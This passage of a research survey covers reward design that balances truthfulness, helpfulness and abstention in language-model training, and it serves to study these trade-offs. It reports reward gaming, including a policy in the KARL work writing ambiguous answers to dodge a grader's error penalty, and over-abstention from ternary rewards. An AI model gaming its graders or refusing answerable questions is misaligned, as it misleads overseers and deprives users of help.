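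In 2023, John Schulman, another co-author, argued that imitation can teach a model to make things up even without rankings, The Decoder reported. The people who write example answers don't know what the model knows. If they supply a correct fact that the model lacks, it learns to state things for which it has no basis. Lin, Gao and colleagues later found that training on unfamiliar knowledge can encourage models to make things up, and that conventional post-training often leads them to state more false facts. InstructGPT's imitation-trained version made things up least often of the three models, but this is weak evidence against Schulman's explanation, because OpenAI measured it on tasks where the supplied text contained the facts the model needed.

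## Reward models that score correctness and helpfulness separately

InstructGPT's reward model learned only from overall rankings. Starting in 2023, several teams trained reward models to predict separate judgments, such as whether an answer contained factual errors, and then combined the predictions. A developer can change the balance between accuracy and responsiveness by adjusting the weight on each prediction, without asking anyone to rank the answers again, but the effect of a new weight is often hard to guess from its size.

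### Three reward models for one answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to answer ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. Workers marked three kinds of fault in its answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages; and missing information. The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault.

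The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each clause, the factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. The default weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Each reward arrives at the end of the clause or sentence it concerns, so the training signal identifies which part of an answer was false, unlike in basic GRPO.

Wu and colleagues compared training with three reward models to training with a single reward model based on the same workers' overall preferences. The factuality model, one of the three, classified 81.6% of sentences as free of factual errors after training with three reward models, 78.1% after training with one, and 74.9% before either kind of training. Workers preferred the three-model version overall in 30.5% of comparisons and the single-model version in 24.5%; the rest were ties. Single faults also seem easier to predict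 than overall quality. The completeness model scored the more complete of two answers higher 70.9% of the time, while the overall-preference model matched the workers' choice 57.2% of the time.

The team then varied the weight on relevance and left the other two weights alone.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Clauses without relevance faults | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
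|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Although the factuality weight stayed at 0.5, lowering the relevance weight made answers more accurate, sentence for sentence, because it reduced the penalty for true but irrelevant sentences. A true sentence made up of two irrelevant clauses earns 0.5 for factuality and loses twice the relevance weight, for a net reward of −0.3 in the first row, −0.1 in the second and +0.1 in the third. At the lowest weight, the model therefore gains by copying background material from the passages. Copying also carries little risk of factual error, since more than 80% of the factual errors that workers found were in direct answers to the question.

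Much of the improvement comes from longer answers, which spread the false sentences over more text. The error rate per sentence is 42% lower in the third row than in the first, but the answers are 46% longer. If sentences are equally long in both, the number of false sentences per answer falls by only about 15%.

Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time, using a separate set of questions. Without the factuality model, which left only relevance and completeness rewarded, the share of error-free sentences fell from 82.5% to 64.0%, below the 73.5% measured before any reinforcement learning. The model answered questions directly, ignored the passages and made up a lot. Without the relevance model, average length rose from 102 to 179 as the model copied long stretches of the passages, and the share of error-free sentences fell to 77.1%. Removing the completeness model had a smaller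 effect, lowering the share to 79.9% and shortening answers slightly.

### Alternatives to fixed weights

In a fixed sum, a high score for one quality can make up for a low score for another. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a rule that limits this. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, each with scores from 0 to 1, and switched between them:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
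- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers. The rule's advantage over adding the two scores is that a very helpful answer can't make up for failing the safety check. On an ordinary prompt, extra caution also doesn't raise the reward of an answer that already passes. However, an answer that passes can still get a lower reward than one that fails. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 fails and gets 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. If a developer used this rule with an accuracy score instead, honest but unhelpful answers could likewise get lower rewards than answers that fail the accuracy check.

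In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at the chip company NVIDIA had about 200 people rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They defined correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so a low correctness score can mean either that an answer contains mistakes or that it leaves something out.

NVIDIA used the ratings in SteerLM, a method that doesn't require choosing weights. It trains a model on answers labeled with their ratings, so a developer can later request a particular combination, such as full marks for correctness with moderate verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with new data, found that requesting 2 out of 4 for verbosity and complexity gave better answers than requesting 4.

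A third alternative is to let the weights depend on the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 ratings for each answer. A small second network uses the prompt to set a weight for each rating, with the weights adding up to 1. The team considered fixed weights too rigid, since safety should matter a lot when a prompt is risky and little when it is a math problem. Most of the ratings tended to rise with verbosity, so the team subtracted just enough of the verbosity rating from each to remove the correlation.

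On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The team built it from a single-score model that scored 83.6. ArmoRM differs from that model in its separate ratings, changing weights and verbosity correction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the changing weights helped.

Because ArmoRM's weights depend only on the prompt, a policy can't reduce the weight on accuracy by writing its answer differently. But the second network learns to set those weights from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. If the people or models that chose the preferred answers gave accuracy too little weight, the network will too.

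### Why raw scores don't simply add up

Reward models can score on very different scales. The paper *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for inspecting reward models, reports tests in which the average score gap between the better and worse answers in a pair was 4 to 10 points for Skywork, a single-score model, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If the two models' scores were added with equal weight, Skywork's would decide almost every comparison.

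Reward models trained on rankings have no fixed zero. The rankings only compare answers to the same prompt, so a model that added 10 to every score for one prompt would fit them equally well. GRPO removes this offset when it subtracts the group's mean score, but the offset can distort any rule that compares scores with a fixed threshold.

Even on a shared scale, scores can vary by different amounts. The *HelpSteer2* team used the following reward, with weights that best separated better from worse answers on RewardBench prompts:

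reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, so the coherence ratings varied little. A one-standard-deviation difference in the human ratings changes the reward by 0.29 for coherence, 0.83 for helpfulness and 1.02 for correctness. By this measure, coherence has about 14% of the influence on the reward.

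Helpfulness and correctness raise a different problem, because people's ratings of the two were highly correlated, at 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the second. At 0.94, a total that weights correctness three times as heavily as helpfulness correlates at about 0.985 with a total that does the reverse. The choice of weights therefore hardly matters for ordinary answers, but it does matter for a list padded with invented clinical trials, which looks helpful and is wrong. Such answers may be rare in the rating data, which would give the reward model few examples of the difference, and may then become common once a policy is trained to raise the reward model's scores.

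The *HelpSteer2* results show that a large weight on correctness does not guarantee truthfulness. After reinforcement learning with the reward above, the model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 0.603 to 0.563. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, in which case the problem would be the test format rather than the weights. Training directly on pairs of answers, with the more helpful one marked as preferred, raised the score to 0.632.

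Under GRPO, a criterion that every sampled answer meets teaches nothing, whatever its weight. It adds the same amount to every reward in the group, and subtracting the mean takes it away again. A criterion that no answer meets is equally useless. For a yes-or-no criterion with weight w that a fraction q of answers meet, the standard deviation it contributes is:

w × √(q(1 − q))

If 99% of answers meet an accuracy criterion with a weight of 3, its weighted score has a standard deviation of 0.30. If half of them meet a formatting criterion with a weight of 1, its standard deviation is 0.50, so it has more influence on training despite its smaller weight. These standard deviations change as the policy learns, even if the weights stay fixed.

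### Rewarding answers that are good on both counts

A developer may care less about a high total than about answers that are both accurate and responsive. One way to express this is to group checklist items so that an answer must pass all of them, and another is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a version for reward models trained on rankings. They pick a reference answer for each quality and transform each score before adding:

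transformed score = log σ(score − reference answer's score)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns the difference in scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the answer to the reference. The sum of the logarithms of two probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so if the judgments of the two qualities are independent, the sum is the log probability that the answer beats the reference on both.

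The next table uses the paper's example, with accuracy and responsiveness as the two qualities.

| | Balanced answer | Lopsided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on accuracy | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Chance of beating the reference on responsiveness | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Chance of beating both references | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sum of transformed scores | −0.21 | −0.81 |

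The two answers' raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum leaves their relative odds unchanged. Training on the transformed scores multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over the lopsided one by 1.8 when the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of 1, and by about 395 when the strength is 0.1.

The transform also reduces the reward for improving a score that is already excellent. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the answer about 10 times as likely under the raw score but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. This should discourage reward hacking, because a reward model probably can't reliably distinguish such answers.

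Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness rather than accuracy. Training on the transformed sum produced answers that beat the starting model's median on both qualities more often than training on the best of nine weighted sums. In tests with a single quality, the transformation also led to fewer needless lists and less stock advice to consult a professional. Subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid step changed nothing, and using the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of zero made results worse. The references also replace weights. Lowering one makes that score level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other quality.

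This method still multiplies the scores, so it has the same problem with refusals. Suppose "I don't know" has a 0.95 chance of beating the reference on accuracy and a 0.05 chance on responsiveness, while a wrong guess has the reverse. Their totals are equal and a correct guess scores higher, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. The designer can fix this by using "I don't know" as the reference for responsiveness, which gives a refusal a 0.5 chance there. If the other numbers stay the same, the model should then answer only when it is more than 78% sure.

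The independence assumption can fail too. If raters mark down the accuracy of any answer they find unhelpful, the sum counts one judgment twice.

### Normalizing each reward first

GRPO adds up the rewards for an answer and then normalizes the total within the group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order loses information. In a group of two answers scored on two yes-or-no criteria, if one answer fails both and the other meets one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (the paper uses the sample standard deviation). The advantages are the same if the second answer meets both criteria.

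GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, which removes differences in units. It then takes the weighted sum of the results and rescales the totals across the whole training batch. Before that rescaling, an answer that meets both criteria gets +1.41 and one that meets a single criterion gets +0.71. A criterion that every answer meets still has no effect, but if a single answer in 16 fails it, that answer now gets −3.75. Such a large penalty is useful if the failure is a rare fabrication and harmful if it is a grader's mistake.

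Liu and colleagues also write that GDPO can separate answers that reach the same total by meeting different criteria. Their formula doesn't do this when two yes-or-no criteria have equal weights and every answer in a group meets exactly one of them. Each answer's two normalized scores are then equal and opposite, so they add up to zero. A refusal that passes only on accuracy therefore gets the same advantage, zero, as a made-up answer that passes only on responsiveness, unless the designer weights the criteria unequally.

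GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the experiments. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to call software tools, reached 32.8% accuracy and used the required format in 80.7% of cases with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy and never used the required format. Training another small model with an added reward for short answers lowered its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO, but only to 29.4% with GDPO.

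Normalizing did not make the weights reliable, however. Keeping answers short was easier than getting them right, and the small math model learned to do it within about 100 steps under either method, though correctness fell at first. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, while cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, it raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this condition, changing the length weight also had more consistent effects.

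Responsiveness is often the easier reward to earn in a rubric as well, since a model can always produce three names when a user asks for three trials. Making credit for responsiveness depend on accuracy may work better than giving accuracy a large weight. But the math experiment didn't reward abstaining, so it doesn't answer the earlier objection that such a gate encourages a model to guess when it knows nothing.

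Other teams have adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, used it to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

### Weighing truthfulness against helpfulness since 2025

Recent work still relies heavily on weighted sums. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the share of verified facts that an answer includes to λ times the average truthfulness of its claims, where the designer chooses the weight λ. A small constant in the average prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. Such an answer then scores 0 for truthfulness, so no value of λ makes it score higher than a doubtful guess. A higher λ does discourage adding doubtful claims to an answer that already contains true ones, because they lower the average.

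Giving truth a large weight in the reward can also lead a model to make off-topic claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a method called FactGRPO, whose reward includes a factuality term and a relevance term. The factuality term dominates, so a model can raise its reward with claims that are true but off-topic. Wu and colleagues' model did much the same in 2023 when they lowered the weight on relevance.

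Putting more weight on a quality does not always produce more of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of different reward weights on a model trained to express its uncertainty faithfully. Lower weights on faithfulness, 5 and 8, gave worse results on that quality than the chosen weight, but so did a higher weight of 25. Removing the reward for accuracy made the model noticeably worse at answering questions.

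The rubric in *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents, models that act through software tools, separate scores for helpfulness and for the safety of their tool choices, tool inputs and final responses. The reward is a weighted average of these four scores, with weights set by type of task.

| Score | Weight on benign tasks | Weight on sensitive tasks | Weight on harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
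| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Tool choice | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Tool inputs | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Final response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

These fixed weights performed about as well as weights that a language model wrote for each task. Across three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and scores for ordinary tool use differed by at most one point. Helpfulness had no weight in 85% of the training examples, because 2,000 of the 2,353 tasks were harmful. Even so, Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, still scored 79.5 on ordinary tool use, down from 83.7.

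Loye and colleagues also trained versions with one score removed. Removing the score for the final response lowered safety by 12.0 points, and removing the one for tool choice lowered it by 5.7. Removing the score for tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered ordinary tool use by 3.8. Without the helpfulness score, ordinary tool use fell by 2.1 points and safety rose slightly.

None of the four scores measures truthfulness alone, but Qwen3-8B still improved from 33.6 to 61.6 on a test of hallucination in tool use, where higher is better. It reached 53.5 with a simpler reward based on a few rules and 56.3 with one based on a single safety verdict, so most of the gain did not require separate scores.

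## Rewards for right, wrong and "I don't know" on short factual questions

A model's response to a short factual question with a known answer can be right, wrong or "I don't know". The balance between accuracy and responsiveness depends on the reward for each of these three outcomes, and a team can change one reward, retrain the model and see the effect. The reward for "I don't know" has a large effect, but the break-even formulas often predict that effect poorly, partly because of how GRPO rescales rewards.

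### Separating "I don't know" from a wrong answer

Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages for the model to consult. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. One run used a binary reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other used a ternary reward, which differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know". The table shows the results on CRAG test questions.

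| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Imitation of reference answers | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. That is worthwhile if an error does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Both differences were larger when the models had to answer from memory, without web pages. The binary model then answered 42.8% of questions correctly and 57.2% incorrectly, while the ternary model answered 38.7% correctly and 16.3% incorrectly.

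The ternary model abstained selectively. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time, while the binary model got nearly all of them wrong. But its caution lowered accuracy more outside CRAG. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, again with retrieved text, the ternary model answered 44.4% of questions correctly, compared with 52.2% for the binary model.

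The grader mattered as much as the reward. In the main runs, a larger model compared each answer with a reference answer. When simple rules replaced that grader, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right, probably because fixed rules reject correct answers worded differently from the reference, so attempting an answer earns less on average than abstaining.

### Penalizing abstention, rewarding it and grading the reasoning

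Wei and colleagues then changed the abstention reward and left the other two alone.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for "I don't know" works best, because it gives the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure scores answers the same way as the reward of 0, so it favors the model trained with that reward. If "I don't know" earns half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores about 52 points per 100 questions, against 49 for the model trained with 0. The reward of −0.5 is harder to defend, because even when "I don't know" loses half a point, the model trained with −0.5 scores 23 points, against 25 for the model trained with 0.

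They also tried adding a score for reasoning. A grader gave the model's written reasoning 1 if it supplied precise, relevant information and 0 if not, and the team combined this with the ternary reward in three ways:

- Multiplying the reward by 1 plus the reasoning score. This doubles the reward for a well-reasoned right answer, but also doubles the penalty for a well-reasoned wrong one.
- Adding half the reasoning score to the reward.
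- Making a right answer's reward depend on its reasoning, so that a right answer with poor reasoning earns nothing.

None of the three rules helped much. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was 37.2 points with no reasoning score, and 37.0, 36.1 and 35.6 with the three rules. Only addition improved the reasoning itself, from 56.6% to 59.1%. The reasoning score may have added too little new information. Before training, the grader passed the reasoning behind 92% of right answers, 12% of wrong ones and no abstentions, so the score mostly reflected whether the answer was right.

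### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, reached a less favorable verdict on the ternary reward. They trained the same Llama model on Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google, and compared the two kinds of reward with their own method, KARL. (Their binary reward gave 0 rather than −1 for errors and abstentions, which makes no difference under GRPO.)

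| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

After training with the ternary reward, the model gave fewer right answers than before. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, abstaining on 83% of questions while its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

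Gao and colleagues trace the problem to early training. They sampled eight answers to each question and looked at the groups that mixed abstentions with attempts, since these are the ones that can teach a model whether to abstain. Most of these groups contained no right answer. In such a group "I don't know" is the best answer available, so GRPO reinforces it. The model then abstains more often and has fewer chances to come across a right answer. If it ends up abstaining every time, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and learning stops. They call this the abstention trap. The ternary run with the smallest batches, 64 questions at a time, ended up abstaining every time.

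The two teams' training conditions may explain why they disagree. The CRAG model could read web pages and reason step by step, while the Natural Questions model answered from memory, without written reasoning, in at most 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model that finds the right answer more often will produce fewer groups made up only of errors and abstentions. When Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained ternary model on Natural Questions without web pages, it got 43.8% right, almost the same as the original model in their set-up. So the ternary reward doesn't always reduce the share of right answers on these questions. But neither team trained a model with the ternary reward on the other's questions, so the explanation remains a guess.

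### Why the size of the abstention reward can stop mattering

Lowering the abstention reward doesn't fix the trap when a group contains only errors and abstentions. Gao and colleagues point out that in such a group, any abstention reward above the error reward gives "I don't know" a positive advantage. The size of that advantage doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

Suppose a group contains only two reward values, a distance d apart, and a fraction q of the answers earn the higher one. The higher reward is then (1 − q)d above the mean, and the standard deviation is d√(q(1 − q)). GRPO divides the first by the second:

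advantage of the better answers = √((1 − q) ÷ q)

advantage of the worse answers = −√(q ÷ (1 − q))

The gap d has canceled out. Take eight answers, six of them wrong and two "I don't know", so that q is 1/4. With rewards of −1 and 0, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each error −0.58. If the abstention reward drops to −0.9, the mean becomes −0.975 and the standard deviation 0.0433, and the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. At exactly −1, all eight rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. A hair above −1, the push toward abstaining is back at full strength. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only when the gap is extremely small.)

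The size of the reward starts to matter once the group has a third reward value. The next table replaces one of the six wrong answers with a right one.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Advantage of "I don't know": 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Advantage of "I don't know": 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | Advantage of the right answer in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | +1.73 | −0.27 | +2.64 |
| −0.5 | +1.73 | +0.19 | +2.50 |
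| 0 | +1.73 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
| +0.5 | +1.73 | +1.07 | +1.68 |

Models seldom sample a right answer to a hard question, so GRPO can teach a model to abstain on these questions even when the reward favors answering. With an abstention reward of −0.9, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. If its chance is 10% and it attempts an answer in six of eight sampled responses, all six attempts fail 53% of the time, and each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.73. Averaged over every possible result, an abstention's advantage is about +0.77, so training pushes the model to abstain. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the average would be slightly negative, and training would push the model to answer.

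### KARL's solvability test and two stages

KARL sets the rewards separately for each group of eight answers to a question. If at least one answer is right, the question counts as solvable, so right answers get +1 and both errors and abstentions get −1. If no answer is right, "I don't know" gets +1 and errors get −1.

Wei and colleagues had tried a fixed version of this idea. They sampled 256 answers to each question before training, labeled the question as beyond the model's knowledge if all 256 were wrong, and gave +1 for abstaining on those questions. Adding this to the ternary reward lowered right minus wrong from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suspect the labels went out of date as the model learned. KARL instead repeats the test every time it samples a group.

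The test favors guessing, since a question that the model gets right only once in 12 attempts has an even chance of counting as solvable in a group of eight attempts. If the other seven responses in the group all attempt an answer, answering has a higher expected advantage than abstaining for the eighth once its chance of being right passes about 22%. That threshold rises to 50% if the other seven all abstain. Under the same reward, a model that already abstains a lot therefore needs more confidence before answering is the better choice.

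For that reason the test alone doesn't remove the trap, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first half of training, a random half of the questions use a binary reward, which scores errors and abstentions the same, so groups of answers containing only those have no effect on training. The other questions use the solvability test, which keeps the model saying "I don't know" some of the time. In the second half of training, every question uses the test, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions. Gao and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this schedule.

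| Version | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability test throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Full two-stage method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| First-stage mixture throughout | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| Binary reward only, then solvability test | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |

In the last version, the model had stopped saying "I don't know" by the end of the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Easy training questions caused a similar failure. When the original model could already answer about 90% of them, KARL produced a model that abstained on 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

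Whether KARL beats the plain ternary reward depends on the cost of an error. On Natural Questions it gave 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it comes out ahead if an error costs less than 1.5 times what a right answer is worth. Gao and colleagues instead rely on a reliability score, which favors KARL by 66.8 to 59.8. In An and Xu (2025), *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, the authors object that an earlier reliability score, apparently the same one, encourages hallucination. The algebra supports them. With T for the share of right answers and U for the share of abstentions, KARL's score simplifies to:

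reliability = T + U(1 − U)

A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and abstains on the other 70% scores 0.51. If it abstains on only 50% and answers the other 20% wrongly, its score rises to 0.55. While the abstention rate is above 50%, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score.

KARL at first used a grader model to sort answers into right, wrong and abstaining, but the policy learned to write ambiguous answers. The grader could count such an answer as right if it contained the correct fact and as uncertain if it didn't, so the policy avoided the penalty for errors. KARL now searches answers for phrases such as "I don't know" before the grader runs.

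After GRPO has calculated the advantages, *TIAR* adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempts in the group that were right. Adding the same amount to the reward instead would also change the group's mean and standard deviation. In the group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, this would cut the right answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54. In a trial of that version, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

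The adjustment seems to have little effect. *TIAR* reports a better balance of missed and needless abstentions than the fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with accuracy almost unchanged. Each result comes from a single training run, and applying the adjustment at 30% strength did worse than either omitting it or using it in full, which suggests the results are quite noisy. When every attempt in a group fails, the adjustment also raises the advantage of abstaining by one point, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that KARL tries to weaken.

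### Varying the penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues instead varied the penalty for a wrong answer, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. They trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards, so the size of the penalty should matter even in groups with only two reward values.

On competition mathematics problems, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. A penalty of 1 achieved most of that reduction, bringing wrong answers down to 6.25% while lowering right answers by about one percentage point. Going from 1 to 10 cut wrong answers by another 3.5 points but right answers by about 25, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least seven times as bad as a right answer is good.

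Training a model with a given penalty did not always make it the best model under that penalty. When the team scored all five mathematics models under each of the five penalties, the model trained with the matching penalty came first in three of the five cases.

A model can recover from near-total abstention, as the same team found with logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With a penalty of 10, a small Qwen model declined 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only about 10% by step 300. It was still sampling a few answers, which training could reinforce. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything, which left no answers to reinforce.

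### Varying the reward for abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and tried four values for the abstention reward. They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Each cell below gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

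| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is too large to be chance. Its accuracy may explain the jump. Without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% of questions right. A model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would switch from answering everything to answering nothing when the break-even confidence passed 46.8%. Granite came close to this, although it was somewhat better than chance at choosing which questions to answer. Qwen's accuracy started at 67.5%, above every break-even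 point in the table, and its abstention rate rose gradually.

At −0.5, the break-even point is 25%, the same as the success rate of a blind guess among four options, so the formula predicts the lack of abstentions.

Reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended math problems. The model almost never said "I don't know", even when the prompt allowed it, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate a set of answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. The version that skipped the imitation stage was right on 66% and wrong on 34%. Teaching abstention thus removed 8 percentage points of errors and 31 points of right answers, although the two runs also used different abstention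 rewards. Jha and colleagues instead compare the version taught to abstain with the original model, and describe the result as a large cut in errors for a modest loss of accuracy.

### Warning a model about the penalty

Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt would be much cheaper than retraining a model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told each model that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, earn 0 for "I don't know", and lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. They also asked it to maximize its expected score. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

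No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical exam questions at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. At a penalty of 25, even the most accurate model would have scored higher by declining every question. Abstention was also very rare on grade-school mathematics. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a problem was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply given the penalty, and then gave a wrong answer.

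Stated penalties had a clearer effect with graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% when an error carried a 100-point penalty. DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates are still far too low for questions this hard, since the models' accuracy without a penalty ranged from 24% to 74%.

Stating the penalty in the training prompts only slightly changed how often a model abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with stated penalties that varied from 0 to 10. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across those penalties, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

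Somewhat newer models do abstain in some settings. When Wei and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 the option to say "I don't know" on CRAG, o3 used it on under 1% of questions and GPT-5 on about 8%. GPT-5 was wrong on 24.7% and o3 on 33.1%. *TIAR* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on questions that a model ought to decline. They declined 83% to 100% of questions whose answers nobody knows, but only 56% to 67% of those with a false premise and 20% to 73% of those that depended on up-to-date information. Neither test stated a penalty for errors, so these results don't show whether the newer models would become more cautious as the penalty increased.

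## Public benchmarks and what they pay for "I don't know"

In the experiments above, models learned to abstain when "I don't know" earned more than a wrong answer. Most public benchmarks, the shared question sets developers use to compare models, score both as zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and three co-authors from OpenAI and Georgia Tech posted in September 2025, argues that this scoring helps explain why models still make things up after post-training. The four published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* in April 2026.

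### Why one more honesty test may not help

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first explains where the errors come from. A pretrained model learns regular patterns such as spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves that a model whose probabilities match its training data will make up such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

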